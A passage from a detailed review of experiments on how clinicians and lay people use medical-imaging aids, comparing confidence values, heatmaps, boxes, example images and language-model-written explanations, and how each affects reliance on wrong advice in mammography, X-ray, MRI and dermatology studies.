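The 25 lay participants overestimated the chance of cancer by an average of 37 percentage points. Practising radiologists overestimated it by less, but still substantially, and barely accounted for how rare cancer is. The lay participants also decided whether to recall each woman, and their decisions followed their estimates. They recalled 38% of the women whom the aid had passed, and often recalled women even when the chance of cancer, calculated from the numbers, was zero.

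The false-alarm rate strongly affected both groups' estimates, while the hit rate had no significant effect on the lay participants' estimates. This could be because the hit rate only varied between 95% and 100%, a much narrower range than that of the false-alarm rate. Still, the results suggest that people will use a false-alarm rate if they have one, and Kunar and colleagues' participants did not have one.

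### Stated accuracy in other tasks, and the limits of this test

Outside visual search, results on stated accuracy are mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reviews experiments in which people trusted a model more when its stated accuracy was higher, though the effect also depended on how accurate the model seemed during use. But in a loan-prediction experiment, stated accuracy had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the model or switched to its answer. Participants in the mammogram experiment could also judge the aid for themselves, because they could recognise the tumours. After a few dozen boxes, even the uninformed groups could have noticed that most were empty.

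The result for search comes from one online experiment, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. They tested only one wording. Telling people how many boxes are false, or how many cancers the aid overlooks, might have changed behaviour in another direction. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports earlier experiments in which mild warnings about an aid's failures had no effect, but stronger ones reduced over-reliance.

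People also may not have been randomly assigned to the groups. The Psychonomic Society describes the assignment as random, but the article's methods section calls the conditions "different experiments" and doesn't describe random assignment. If the groups took part at different times, some of the small difference between them could be due to who signed up.

Cancer was also about ten times as common as in real screening. Radiologists diagnosed breast cancer in 6.2 women per 1,000 in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covers 461,818 women in Germany. At that rate, far fewer than one box in six would be right, so "83%" would be even further from the chance that a box is right.

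Radiologists may also start with a different attitude to the aid. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 54,991 women in which radiologists discussed suspicious mammograms before deciding whom to recall. They recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the software had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist. The radiologists presumably recalled only the most convincing of the software's cases, so if they had recalled more, a smaller share would have had cancer. Even so, the gap suggests that these experts tended to under-use the software. If so, telling them how accurate it was might have helped.

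### Confidence values on each mark

A confidence value for each mark, unlike an overall rate, could help a reader accept the strong marks and check the weak ones, if the value is informative and the reader understands it.

Neither condition is easy to meet. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), readers of X-rays saw a model's diagnosis, a heatmap and a confidence percentage. The software calculated the percentage from the model's output probability p as |2p − 1|, so a probability of 0.5 appeared as 0%, 0.75 as 50% and 0.9 as 80%. A reader who saw "50%" could easily have thought the diagnosis was as likely to be wrong as right, although the model's probability for it was 75%.

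In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) tested confidence values in a search task. Lay participants looked for clusters of calcium specks in artificial images that resembled breast tissue, and 40% of the images contained a cluster. The aid was interactive, so its marks stayed hidden until a participant clicked on a suspicious place. If the aid had a mark there, a coloured circle appeared with a confidence value from 1 to 100. The aid marked 90% of the clusters and made an average of two false marks per image.

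In the first experiment, with just over 40 people, the aid made no significant difference. Participants found 67.3% of the clusters without it and 65.7% with it, and the number of false positives hardly changed. They did follow the values on the marks, however, and were more likely to report a target where the value was higher.

This was true of false marks as well, which is worrying because high values were no more typical of true marks than of false ones. A true mark's value depended on how many people had found that cluster without help in an earlier experiment, and the researchers gave false marks random values from the same distribution. Participants therefore could not have used the values to tell true marks from false ones, but they still trusted the high numbers. In the three conditions with the aid, across both experiments, they reported a target at 68% of the false marks they uncovered,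 compared with 87% of the true ones.

The absence of a mark was also persuasive. When participants clicked on a place and no mark appeared, they reported a target there only about 3% of the time. Du-Crow and colleagues think this reassurance may be why the aid did not increase false positives, even though participants accepted many of the false marks they saw.

The first experiment compared the aid with no aid, so it can't separate the effect of the confidence values from the effect of the marks. The second experiment isolated the effect of one kind of confidence value. All 43 participants used the interactive aid in both conditions, and in one they also saw a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the whole image was to contain a target. The score made them spend 1.9 seconds longer on each image. The share of clusters they found went from 64.1% to 67.1%, and false positives went from 0.33 to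 0.40 per image, but neither change was statistically significant.

Participants responded clearly to the score, although the averages don't show it. They raised fewer false positives on most low-scoring images than when the same images had no score, and over a third more on images that scored above 7. Only a score of 10 justified extra suspicion, because 28 of the 34 images with that score contained a target. Only 5 of the 17 images that scored 8 or 9 did (29%), compared with 40% of the whole set. Participants had no way of knowing this, so they understandably treated an 8 or 9 as suspicious too.

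The experiments therefore show that a number on a mark or an image changes decisions, but they provide little evidence about how much a well-calibrated number would help. Du-Crow and colleagues cite an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which lay observers found more targets with coloured outlines that indicated the probability of a target than with plain marks.

Low displayed confidence may change users' behaviour more than high displayed confidence. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, participants agreed with the aid less often and took longer to decide when it displayed low confidence. High confidence did not significantly increase agreement. It was associated with a very small fall in performance, which the researchers think may reflect over-reliance on an aid that was right about 80% of the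 time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no benefit from confidence information in a vehicle-management task.

### Radiologists who saw predictive values

One experiment gave radiologists the kind of figure that the red-box sentence left out. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) asked 20 radiologists from seven Dutch hospitals to assess lung nodules (small lumps that may or may not be cancer) on seven CT scans. The radiologists assessed each scan without the aid, then saw its findings and could change their answers. Each nodule that the aid classified as malignant came with the probability that such a classification is correct, which was 25%, 30% or 38%. For nodules classified as benign, the probability ranged from 94% to more than 99%.

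Before starting, all the radiologists went through a tutorial on what the aid could do and where it tended to fail. Half also answered questions about it and received feedback. The tutorials improved their understanding of the aid, from an average of 5.7 correct answers out of 11 to 8.6, and the version with questions worked no better than the one without.

The aid changed relatively few decisions. In 140 assessments, the radiologists changed the number of nodules in 27, the probability of cancer in 32 and the follow-up advice in 12. Most changes were towards greater suspicion, even though the radiologists could see that a "malignant" verdict was more likely to be wrong than right. Their follow-up advice was correct in 94 assessments without the aid and 100 with it, and only one correct recommendation became incorrect.

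It's hard to say how much the predictive values or the tutorials contributed, because every radiologist received both. All seven patients had lung cancer, so the experiment could not measure how often the aid would lead radiologists to suspect cancer in a healthy person.

Ewals and colleagues varied whether the aid's verdicts came with an explanation. Half of the radiologists also saw a list of each nodule's features, such as its diameter and the shape of its edge. The list had no significant effect on how many assessments they changed, but with four groups of five people, the study could have detected only a large effect. The list did reduce their trust in the aid. Some of them noticed that nodules with similar features had received different verdicts, and wondered why.

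Ewals and colleagues suggest that this loss of trust may have been appropriate, since the model may well be inconsistent. But two expert radiologists had written by hand the features that participants believed came from the aid. The model may have treated two nodules differently because of features that the radiologists' list did not include.

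## Do heatmaps, boxes and comparison images help readers catch the aid's mistakes?

Most researchers who have tried heatmaps, boxes or comparison images on clinicians report benefits, but few have tested what happens when the aid is wrong. In most of those tests, readers kept following the bad advice. In one, six radiologists followed it about half as often when it came with a heatmap.

### What 51 studies measured

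A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image-reading software. In 37 of them, the explanation was a heatmap or another display of how much each part or feature of the image had influenced the output. The median study had ten participants. The reviewers rated only eight studies at low risk of bias, partly because they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten participants as high-risk.

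The table shows the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

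Clinicians usually found the explanations clear and useful, and about two-thirds of the studies that measured decisions found an improvement. A positive result for trust means that clinicians trusted the aid more, which is a benefit only if the aid is reliable. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect people from wrong advice, and equal numbers found harm and benefit.

The 23 positive results for decisions also overstate what explanations contribute. Ud Din and colleagues accepted either an unexplained aid or no aid as the baseline, so a study could count as positive just because the advice was good. In one of their examples, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% with no aid to 88.5% with explained advice, but it was already 87.7% with unexplained advice.

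The largest study in the review had 118 participants, who were not medical experts. Some saw heatmaps, and others saw a copy of the image altered just enough to change the model's answer. People understood the altered copies better than the heatmaps, trusted them more and were more satisfied with them. These ratings don't show whether the copies helped anyone notice a wrong answer.

The six tests of whether explanations protect against wrong advice had between 6 and 28 participants each. Two found a benefit, and in both, the researchers had designed the explanation to make clinicians weigh alternatives. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with specialists benefiting most. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis.

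The other four tests were less encouraging. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate with coloured heatmaps than with the aid's predictions alone. Six clinicians who saw typical examples and scores for clinical features became more confident in the aid's predictions, whether these were right or wrong. The ten clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* followed the aid 86% of the time, even on cases that had been deliberately misclassified. Without a comparable rate for unexplained advice, this doesn't show that explanations made them more compliant. The last test, on breast cancer diagnosis, found that more detailed explanations led to worse decisions.

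### Adding a heatmap to the advice

The neurosurgeon study, one of the eight with a low risk of bias, separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the aid's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heatmap. Adding the heatmap raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made in response to the heatmap were for the worse.

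These figures suggest that the neurosurgeons rarely changed their minds. If all 35 judged all 25 scans, 0.8 points is a net gain of 7 correct answers out of 875. If every change also made a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, they changed only about 18 answers.

Twenty-eight clinicians took part in the breast cancer study. The simplest version of the aid gave only its advice. The others added confidence scores, then a map of the tumour's location, then a more detailed map with confidence scores. As the detail increased, the clinicians understood the explanations less well, made worse decisions and did not trust the aid more.

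It isn't clear whether the clinicians in this study relied on the aid too little or too much, and the two problems call for opposite remedies. Ud Din and colleagues describe the harm as lower diagnostic accuracy in one passage and as lower agreement in another. If the clinicians agreed less with an aid that was usually right, the problem was under-reliance. But the reviewers also cite this study as one in which explanations improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong, which suggests over-reliance.

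Only one of the eight studies with a low risk of bias tested how heatmaps affected diagnoses during routine work. Forty-five emergency physicians received an aid's predictions about COVID-19 pneumonia, with heatmaps, while treating patients. The reviewers report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. This shows that clinicians can disregard explained advice, but the heatmaps' own effect is unknown because the physicians always received them with the predictions. The same limitation applies to a more favourable result from three hospitals, where clinicians graded narrowed neck arteries more accurately with an explained aid.

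Most of these tasks involved judging something already in view. In the review's closest study to visual search, ten radiologists looked for prostate lesions on MRI scans, and heatmaps and similar displays did not help them find more lesions. In a companion study, ten radiologists complained that such displays often pointed to the wrong place. In a search, a misplaced heatmap could draw the reader's eyes away from the target.

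Seven radiologists in a separate prostate study did better with an interactive aid that explained its output in terms of clinical features. The reviewers take the contrast as evidence that the type of explanation matters. It may, but the studies also differed in design and task.

### Heatmaps that radiologists could open or ignore

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps on mammograms by giving 92 radiologists some deliberately wrong advice. The radiologists rated each breast on 15 mammograms, making 2,760 decisions. They believed the suggested BI-RADS ratings came from a real AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories.

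The radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

Ud Din and colleagues cite this as an experiment with 92 radiologists in which explanations did not reduce over-reliance, but only three of its seven groups were used to test explanations, or about 40 people if the groups were of similar size. One of these groups had suggestions alone, one could also open a heatmap, and one could open a heatmap and a chart of the features that had supposedly influenced the suggestion. The other four groups had the heatmap and chart, and differed in whether they watched a video about the strengths or weaknesses of medical AI.

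The researchers found no significant difference in errors between those three groups, but their measure of error may have hidden a difference. They scored each rating by how far it was above or below the correct category. When they compared radiologists with different amounts of experience with such aids, the scores averaged 0.05 for one group and 0.06 for the other. More than a third of ratings were wrong, so the averages could be this small only if ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low.

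The wrong suggestions would also cancel out in the average error, because four were too high and four were too low by the same total amount. A radiologist who accepted all eight could have the same average error as one who rejected them all. If the researchers compared the explanation groups on this average, they could hardly have detected a change in over-reliance.

The overall results are more informative because six of the seven groups could open a heatmap, so most of the radiologists who did so badly with wrong suggestions had one available. If the groups were equal in size and the group without heatmaps never chose the correct category when the suggestion was wrong, the other six would still have chosen it only about a third of the time. The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but radiologists who had them were still highly vulnerable to wrong suggestions.

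The radiologists opened the heatmap on 83% of the mammograms for which it was available, so this result was not due to their ignoring the heatmaps. But they looked at the chart for more than two seconds on only 9%, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether charts can help.

However, the radiologists may not have been using the heatmap as an explanation. On 52% of mammograms, they opened it before the suggested rating. They had no advice to question yet, so the heatmap worked more like the marks of an ordinary detection aid, showing them where to look.

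A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand to show where disease was most likely, so they were not a model's output either. They may have been better guides to the image than computed heatmaps, but they could not reveal a flaw in a model's reasoning.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no effect of experience in reading mammograms. They used the average error for this comparison too, so the result doesn't seriously challenge the finding by Dratsch and colleagues that very experienced radiologists resist wrong ratings better than others. The participants in the Rezazade Mehrizi study also had less practice than specialist screeners, since more than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week. They used their own screens rather than clinical monitors.

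### Boxes compared with example images

A 2022 US experiment compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. Of the 220 physicians who took part, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters of the participants were residents (doctors still in specialist training).

Each physician judged eight X-rays. They looked at each one without help, then saw a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI system. They could accept, edit or reject the diagnosis, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas on which the diagnosis was based. Others saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested disease.

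| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes | Comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes significantly improved decisions when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was not significant, but each person saw only two such cases, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a difference. If the groups were equal in size, 2.5 percentage points amounts to only five or six correct diagnoses out of 220 in each group.

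Taken at face value, these figures favour boxes for any aid that is right more than a quarter of the time, because boxes helped three times as much when the advice was correct as they hurt when it was wrong. But neither explanation made the physicians good at catching the aid's errors. When the advice was wrong, their final diagnosis was wrong about three-quarters of the time, even though they had already looked at the X-ray themselves.

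The comparison images produced no clear improvement, even though they might have been expected to help more. When the aid suggested the wrong disease, the physicians saw a typical example of that disease next to an X-ray that showed something else. They also spent longer considering the advice than the physicians with boxes did.

The researchers attribute the advantage of boxes to "simple trust", or reliance without verification. They measured it by whether a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the advice and how quickly the physician reached it, with fast agreement indicating high simple trust and fast disagreement indicating low. By this measure, physicians trusted boxes more than comparison images, whether the advice was right or wrong.

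Physicians who decide quickly may still have checked the advice, though. A box points to one place, which they can inspect in seconds, while a comparison image requires them to look back and forth between two X-rays. A physician who had already spotted the pneumonia would also accept a correct diagnosis quickly. Quick acceptance is more convincing evidence of a missing check when the advice is wrong, because a careful check should have led the physician to reject it.

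Expertise unexpectedly affected whether boxes helped more than comparison images. When the advice was right, boxes helped the non-radiologists more only if the aid displayed high confidence, and the radiologists more only if it displayed low confidence. It's hard to know why, because the researchers also drew tighter boxes and chose more typical examples for high-confidence advice. The physicians may have been responding to the displayed confidence, the quality of the explanation or both.

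Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment compares boxes with comparison images but can't show whether either is better than advice alone. Participants' ratings of how useful the advice was would not have shown this, because the ratings did not differ significantly between the two explanations even though accuracy did.

### Smaller studies

Another experiment with chest X-rays suggests that annotations help people with less expertise most. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that physicians in internal and emergency medicine became significantly more accurate after receiving annotated advice, while radiologists improved only slightly, presumably because they needed less help finding the abnormality.

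In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists with 2.5 to 20 years of experience judged whether 200 breast lesions were benign or malignant. The task was difficult because all the lesions were rated BI-RADS 4, which means suspicious enough for a biopsy. Ud Din and colleagues report that the radiologists' accuracy improved with the explained aid, but rate the study as having a high risk of bias because of its size. The radiologists also saw images cropped to the lesion, so they did not have to search.

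*A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound diagnosis* describes a test of comparison images with nine radiologists. They rated ultrasound scans without the model, then saw its estimated risk of cancer together with similar examples, each scored for how much it had contributed to that estimate. Any change in their ratings could therefore be due to either the estimate or the examples.

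The design of a heatmap may also matter. In *Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024), 16 clinicians tried several versions. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians were more accurate with heatmaps built from a network's lower-level features than with the coarser ones built from its higher-level features. A null result for one heatmap therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from another, but comparing heatmaps can't show that the best of them is better than no heatmap.

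### Six radiologists who followed less bad advice

The strongest evidence that heatmaps can help comes from Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists at a cancer hospital in Milan read 200 mammograms alone, then with an aid's advice, and then with the same aid and Grad-CAM heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly changed the aid's advice by one category on 30% of the mammograms, which made 60 altered cases for each radiologist and 360 in total.

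For half of these, the radiologist saw the advice before making a decision, and the researchers counted following the wrong advice as automation bias. For the other half, the radiologist saw the advice after making an initial decision. If the radiologist then switched from a correct answer to the wrong one advised, the researchers counted it as anchoring bias.

| | Advice alone | Advice with a heatmap |
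|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Switched to wrong advice shown later | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps helped the two least experienced radiologists most. When wrong advice was shown first, they followed 41.7% of it without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The two most experienced radiologists followed 30.0% without heatmaps and about one in six with them.

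Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall, and radiologists at all three experience levels improved. But there were only two at each level, and all six worked at the same hospital, so others might respond differently.

The statistics are also hard to reconcile. For advice shown first, AuntMinnieEurope reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56, meaning that heatmaps reduced the odds of following wrong advice by 44%. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.38, a much larger effect. The reported margin of error is also about half as wide as one would expect from 180 decisions in each condition, perhaps because the statistical model included other decisions. The claim that heatmaps halved the problem relies on the raw counts, and the adjusted effect is smaller.

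The order of the readings is a more serious problem. Every radiologist used the heatmaps last, after reading the same 200 mammograms twice. Leaving at least a month between sessions and shuffling the images would have reduced memory of individual images, but wouldn't have removed the benefit of practice. A radiologist who has seen a difficult mammogram twice may be more certain about it the third time, and so harder to mislead.

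The radiologists had also used the aid once before. Nobody told them about the altered advice, but it was wrong so often that they may have become suspicious. To separate these effects from the effect of heatmaps, the researchers would have needed a group who used the aid without heatmaps in both the second and third sessions.

If the radiologists had just become more suspicious, they should also have rejected more good advice. On the unaltered mammograms, their accuracy was 90.1% with heatmaps and 86.2% without any aid, so they clearly didn't reject all of the advice. A more useful comparison would be with their accuracy when they had the advice but no heatmap. If that was above 90.1%, the heatmaps or the growing suspicion made them less accurate on these mammograms.

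The researchers may have made the errors unusually easy to catch by the way they created them. They altered the advice, but the heatmaps came from the model. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, a radiologist could have seen advice that a breast was suspicious beside a heatmap based on the model's original, more reassuring output. The mismatch would be a clue that something was wrong. When a real aid makes a mistake, the same faulty computation produces both the advice and the heatmap, so they are more likely to agree.

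### Why the results disagree

In both mammography experiments, radiologists chose a BI-RADS category or something similar, 27% to 30% of the advice was wrong, and most or all of the wrong advice was off by only one category. A difference in the amount of wrong advice is therefore unlikely to explain why only the Milan radiologists seemed to benefit from heatmaps.

The choice of measure may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Pesapane and colleagues counted how often radiologists followed wrong advice, the behaviour explanations are supposed to change. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues may have compared their groups on an average in which that behaviour cancelled out. If heatmaps had halved over-reliance in their experiment, a direct count would probably have shown it, even with groups of about 13 people.

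The neurosurgeons' results also look less contradictory given that they measure accuracy across all scans. Suppose an aid is wrong on 10% of scans, and heatmaps reduce the share of wrong advice that readers follow from 36% to 18%. Overall accuracy would rise by only 1.8 percentage points. The neurosurgeons gained 0.8 points overall, so they may still have improved substantially on the few scans where the aid was wrong. To find out, researchers would have to report accuracy on those scans separately.

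The timing of the heatmap could matter too. The Milan radiologists saw it alongside the advice, when it could help them question that advice. In the earlier experiment, radiologists often opened the heatmap first, so they may already have been concentrating on the highlighted area when they saw the suggested rating.

The Milan radiologists were also breast specialists, while many of the others read few mammograms. Specialists may be better at noticing when a highlighted area doesn't justify the advice. But within the Milan group, the least experienced radiologists improved the most, so benefiting from heatmaps does not seem to require greater expertise.

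The main reasons to doubt the Milan result are still the order of the readings and the possible mismatch between advice and heatmap. Seeing heatmaps last doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the neurosurgeons also saw them last and barely changed their answers. But unlike the Milan readers, the neurosurgeons didn't have two earlier sessions, months apart, to become familiar with the scans and the aid. The mismatch could matter even more, because it would give readers a warning that they wouldn't get when the aid made a genuine mistake.

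## Do written reasons persuade people even when the aid is wrong?

Written reasons made lay people follow a diagnostic aid more closely, whether it was right or wrong. Doctors accepted wrong advice much more often with some written formats but not with others. One widely reported finding that doctors resist wrong advice comes from a test that had little chance of detecting the opposite.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns diagnosis rather than search, so it is relevant to how readers judge a suspicious patch they have found, not to whether they overlook one elsewhere. If written reasons make a harmless patch look more like cancer, a reader checking the aid's marks on a mammogram will probably raise more false alarms.

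### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

Each lay participant judged 12 photographs as either melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Half of the photographs in the pool showed melanomas. The aid was right about ten of each person's photographs and wrong about two. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four formats: a prediction with a confidence value, a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images, or written reasons.

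An image classifier made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a separate language model that can process images, wrote the reasons. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and told it to explain that answer from the photograph. The text therefore couldn't show how the classifier had reached its answer, and when the classifier was wrong, the researchers were in effect asking GPT-4V to justify a mistake.

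The table shows how much the aid changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Format | When the aid was right | When the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) is a trade-press account of the journal version. It gives the same figures for written reasons when the aid was right, and for both written reasons and predictions alone when it was wrong.

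Written reasons produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for a prediction alone, because the aid was right five times out of six. With a less accurate aid, the same behaviour could have produced a loss.

Written reasons widened the gap between people's results on right and wrong advice by about 11 points compared with a bare prediction, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.032). Neither the extra benefit when the aid was right (p = 0.183) nor the extra harm when it was wrong (p = 0.108) was significant on its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence that written reasons made people rely more on the aid than of how much harm they did. The estimate of harm is rough because each person saw only two wrong predictions.

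People also seem to have paid little attention to how good the reasons were. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the aid was right but the explanation was poor, people gained about 11 points more from written reasons than from heatmaps, and about 9 more than from similar images. When the aid was wrong but the explanation was rated highly, they lost 12 points more with written reasons than with heatmaps.

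An explanation of a wrong answer can get a high rating because the features it mentions may actually be present. Xu and colleagues say that the text rarely contained invented signs, but often cited criteria that were ambiguous or only partly met. In one case, the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the text cited the mole's asymmetry, meaning that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too.

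The preparation for the task may have made the written reasons more persuasive. Before starting, participants studied a checklist of warning signs, including asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours. The researchers told GPT-4V to follow the same checklist. Unlike the heatmaps and similar images, the written reasons therefore applied a rule that participants had just learned from the researchers. People without this training might have found the text less convincing, or been even less able to question it.

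When the aid was wrong, lay people's confidence also matched their accuracy less closely with written reasons than with the other formats.

### Physicians who had little accuracy to lose

The physicians had a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with no list to choose from. The aid was right on about 79% of cases. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time.

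The physicians improved most with a prediction alone, by 25.8 points, compared with 21.6 with heatmaps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written reasons. The 8.1-point gap between a prediction alone and written reasons isn't statistically significant (the preprint gives p = 0.268 in its main text and 0.205 in a table). The 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better, so written reasons may have held the physicians back considerably or not at all.

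On cases the aid got wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about two points in any format. Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient. Zewe goes further in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, saying that clinicians "caught AI errors".

Stable accuracy does not show that the physicians caught the aid's errors. Suppose a physician would have misdiagnosed a photograph as eczema, but instead adopted the aid's wrong answer, Lyme disease. Both answers are wrong, so accuracy stays the same even though the aid changed the diagnosis. If the physicians had copied every mistake, their accuracy on those cases could have fallen by only about 11.5 points, assuming those cases were as hard as the rest. Lay people's accuracy could have fallen by about 70 points. The results do suggest that physicians who knew the right answer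 tended to keep it, but very few knew it.

A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the aid's wrong diagnosis. The physicians typed their answers, so the researchers should be able to count this from their data.

Xu and colleagues' second measure has a similar weakness. They labelled people "deferential" if all their correct answers were on images that the aid also got right. A physician who ignored the aid and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three-in-four chance of also misreading all of the two or three images the aid got wrong, and so of being labelled deferential.

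This makes it harder to interpret a comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians. More of the students were deferential by this definition, and the researchers take this as evidence that expertise protects people. It may well do so, but less skilled people would score as more deferential even if nobody used the aid. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate without the aid (65.8% compared with 72.5%), which the researchers take as a sign that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

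Written reasons may have helped physicians judge when to seek a second opinion, even though their diagnoses were no better than with a bare prediction. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without an aid, and the improvement persisted when the aid was wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded how often doctors abandoned a correct answer. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered written questions alone, then saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported the answer before making a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

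In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Doctors who start with the right answer can therefore be persuaded to abandon it. The role of the citations is less certain, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary whether a source seemed supportive. A doctor who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to think a source supported it, despite instructions to rate the sources separately. No group saw the model's answers without sources, so some of the 15 reversals might have happened without them.

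### Seeing the aid's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the aid's answer. Half diagnosed each image alone and then saw the answer. The other half saw the image and the answer together, then reconsidered with the answer hidden. Everyone made two decisions per image, so both groups had the same number of chances to reconsider.

The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The two versions differed by half a point among lay people (p = 0.650) and by two points among physicians (p = 0.572).

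The researchers nevertheless conclude that seeing the aid first makes people more deferential. Among lay people, the share labelled deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but the difference was not significant for any format after adjusting for participants' backgrounds. Among physicians, the increase was largest with written reasons, at 19 points. That is three or four people if the eight groups of physicians were equal in size, with about 19 in each.

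*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), presents the order effect with much more certainty, saying that physicians became "noticeably more likely to defer" when they saw the aid's suggestion first. The evidence for this in the experiment is weak, especially since the label "deferential" also covers people who were simply wrong. The idea is still plausible, and it led the researchers to recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing advice.

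In earlier research on diagnostic software, however, suggestions improved accuracy more when doctors received them before forming a first hypothesis.

### Radiologists given step-by-step reasons

The most favourable result for written reasons comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). Its participants were 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A case consisted of a few sentences about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images.

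One group worked without an aid. The other three received advice from GPT-4, one as a short answer with little or no explanation, one as a step-by-step account of the reasoning, and one as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each.

Radiologists given step-by-step reasons were 12.2 points more accurate than those without an aid and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the short answer. The second difference was barely significant (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2 points).

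Telling the language model to reason step by step also changed its advice. The step-by-step advice was correct in 16 of the 20 cases, and the short answer was correct in 15. Each case is worth 5 points of a radiologist's score, so better advice, rather than better explanation, could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice and its explanation were correct, step-by-step reasons still had a significant advantage over the short answer (p = 0.016). When they analysed only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the short answer.

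The second check is less damaging than it seems, because it discards many cases and leaves readers little room to improve. It also provides almost no evidence about wrong advice. The radiologists with ranked lists usually followed the aid's mistakes, so for them to score 95.8%, the aid must have been right on nearly all of the remaining cases.

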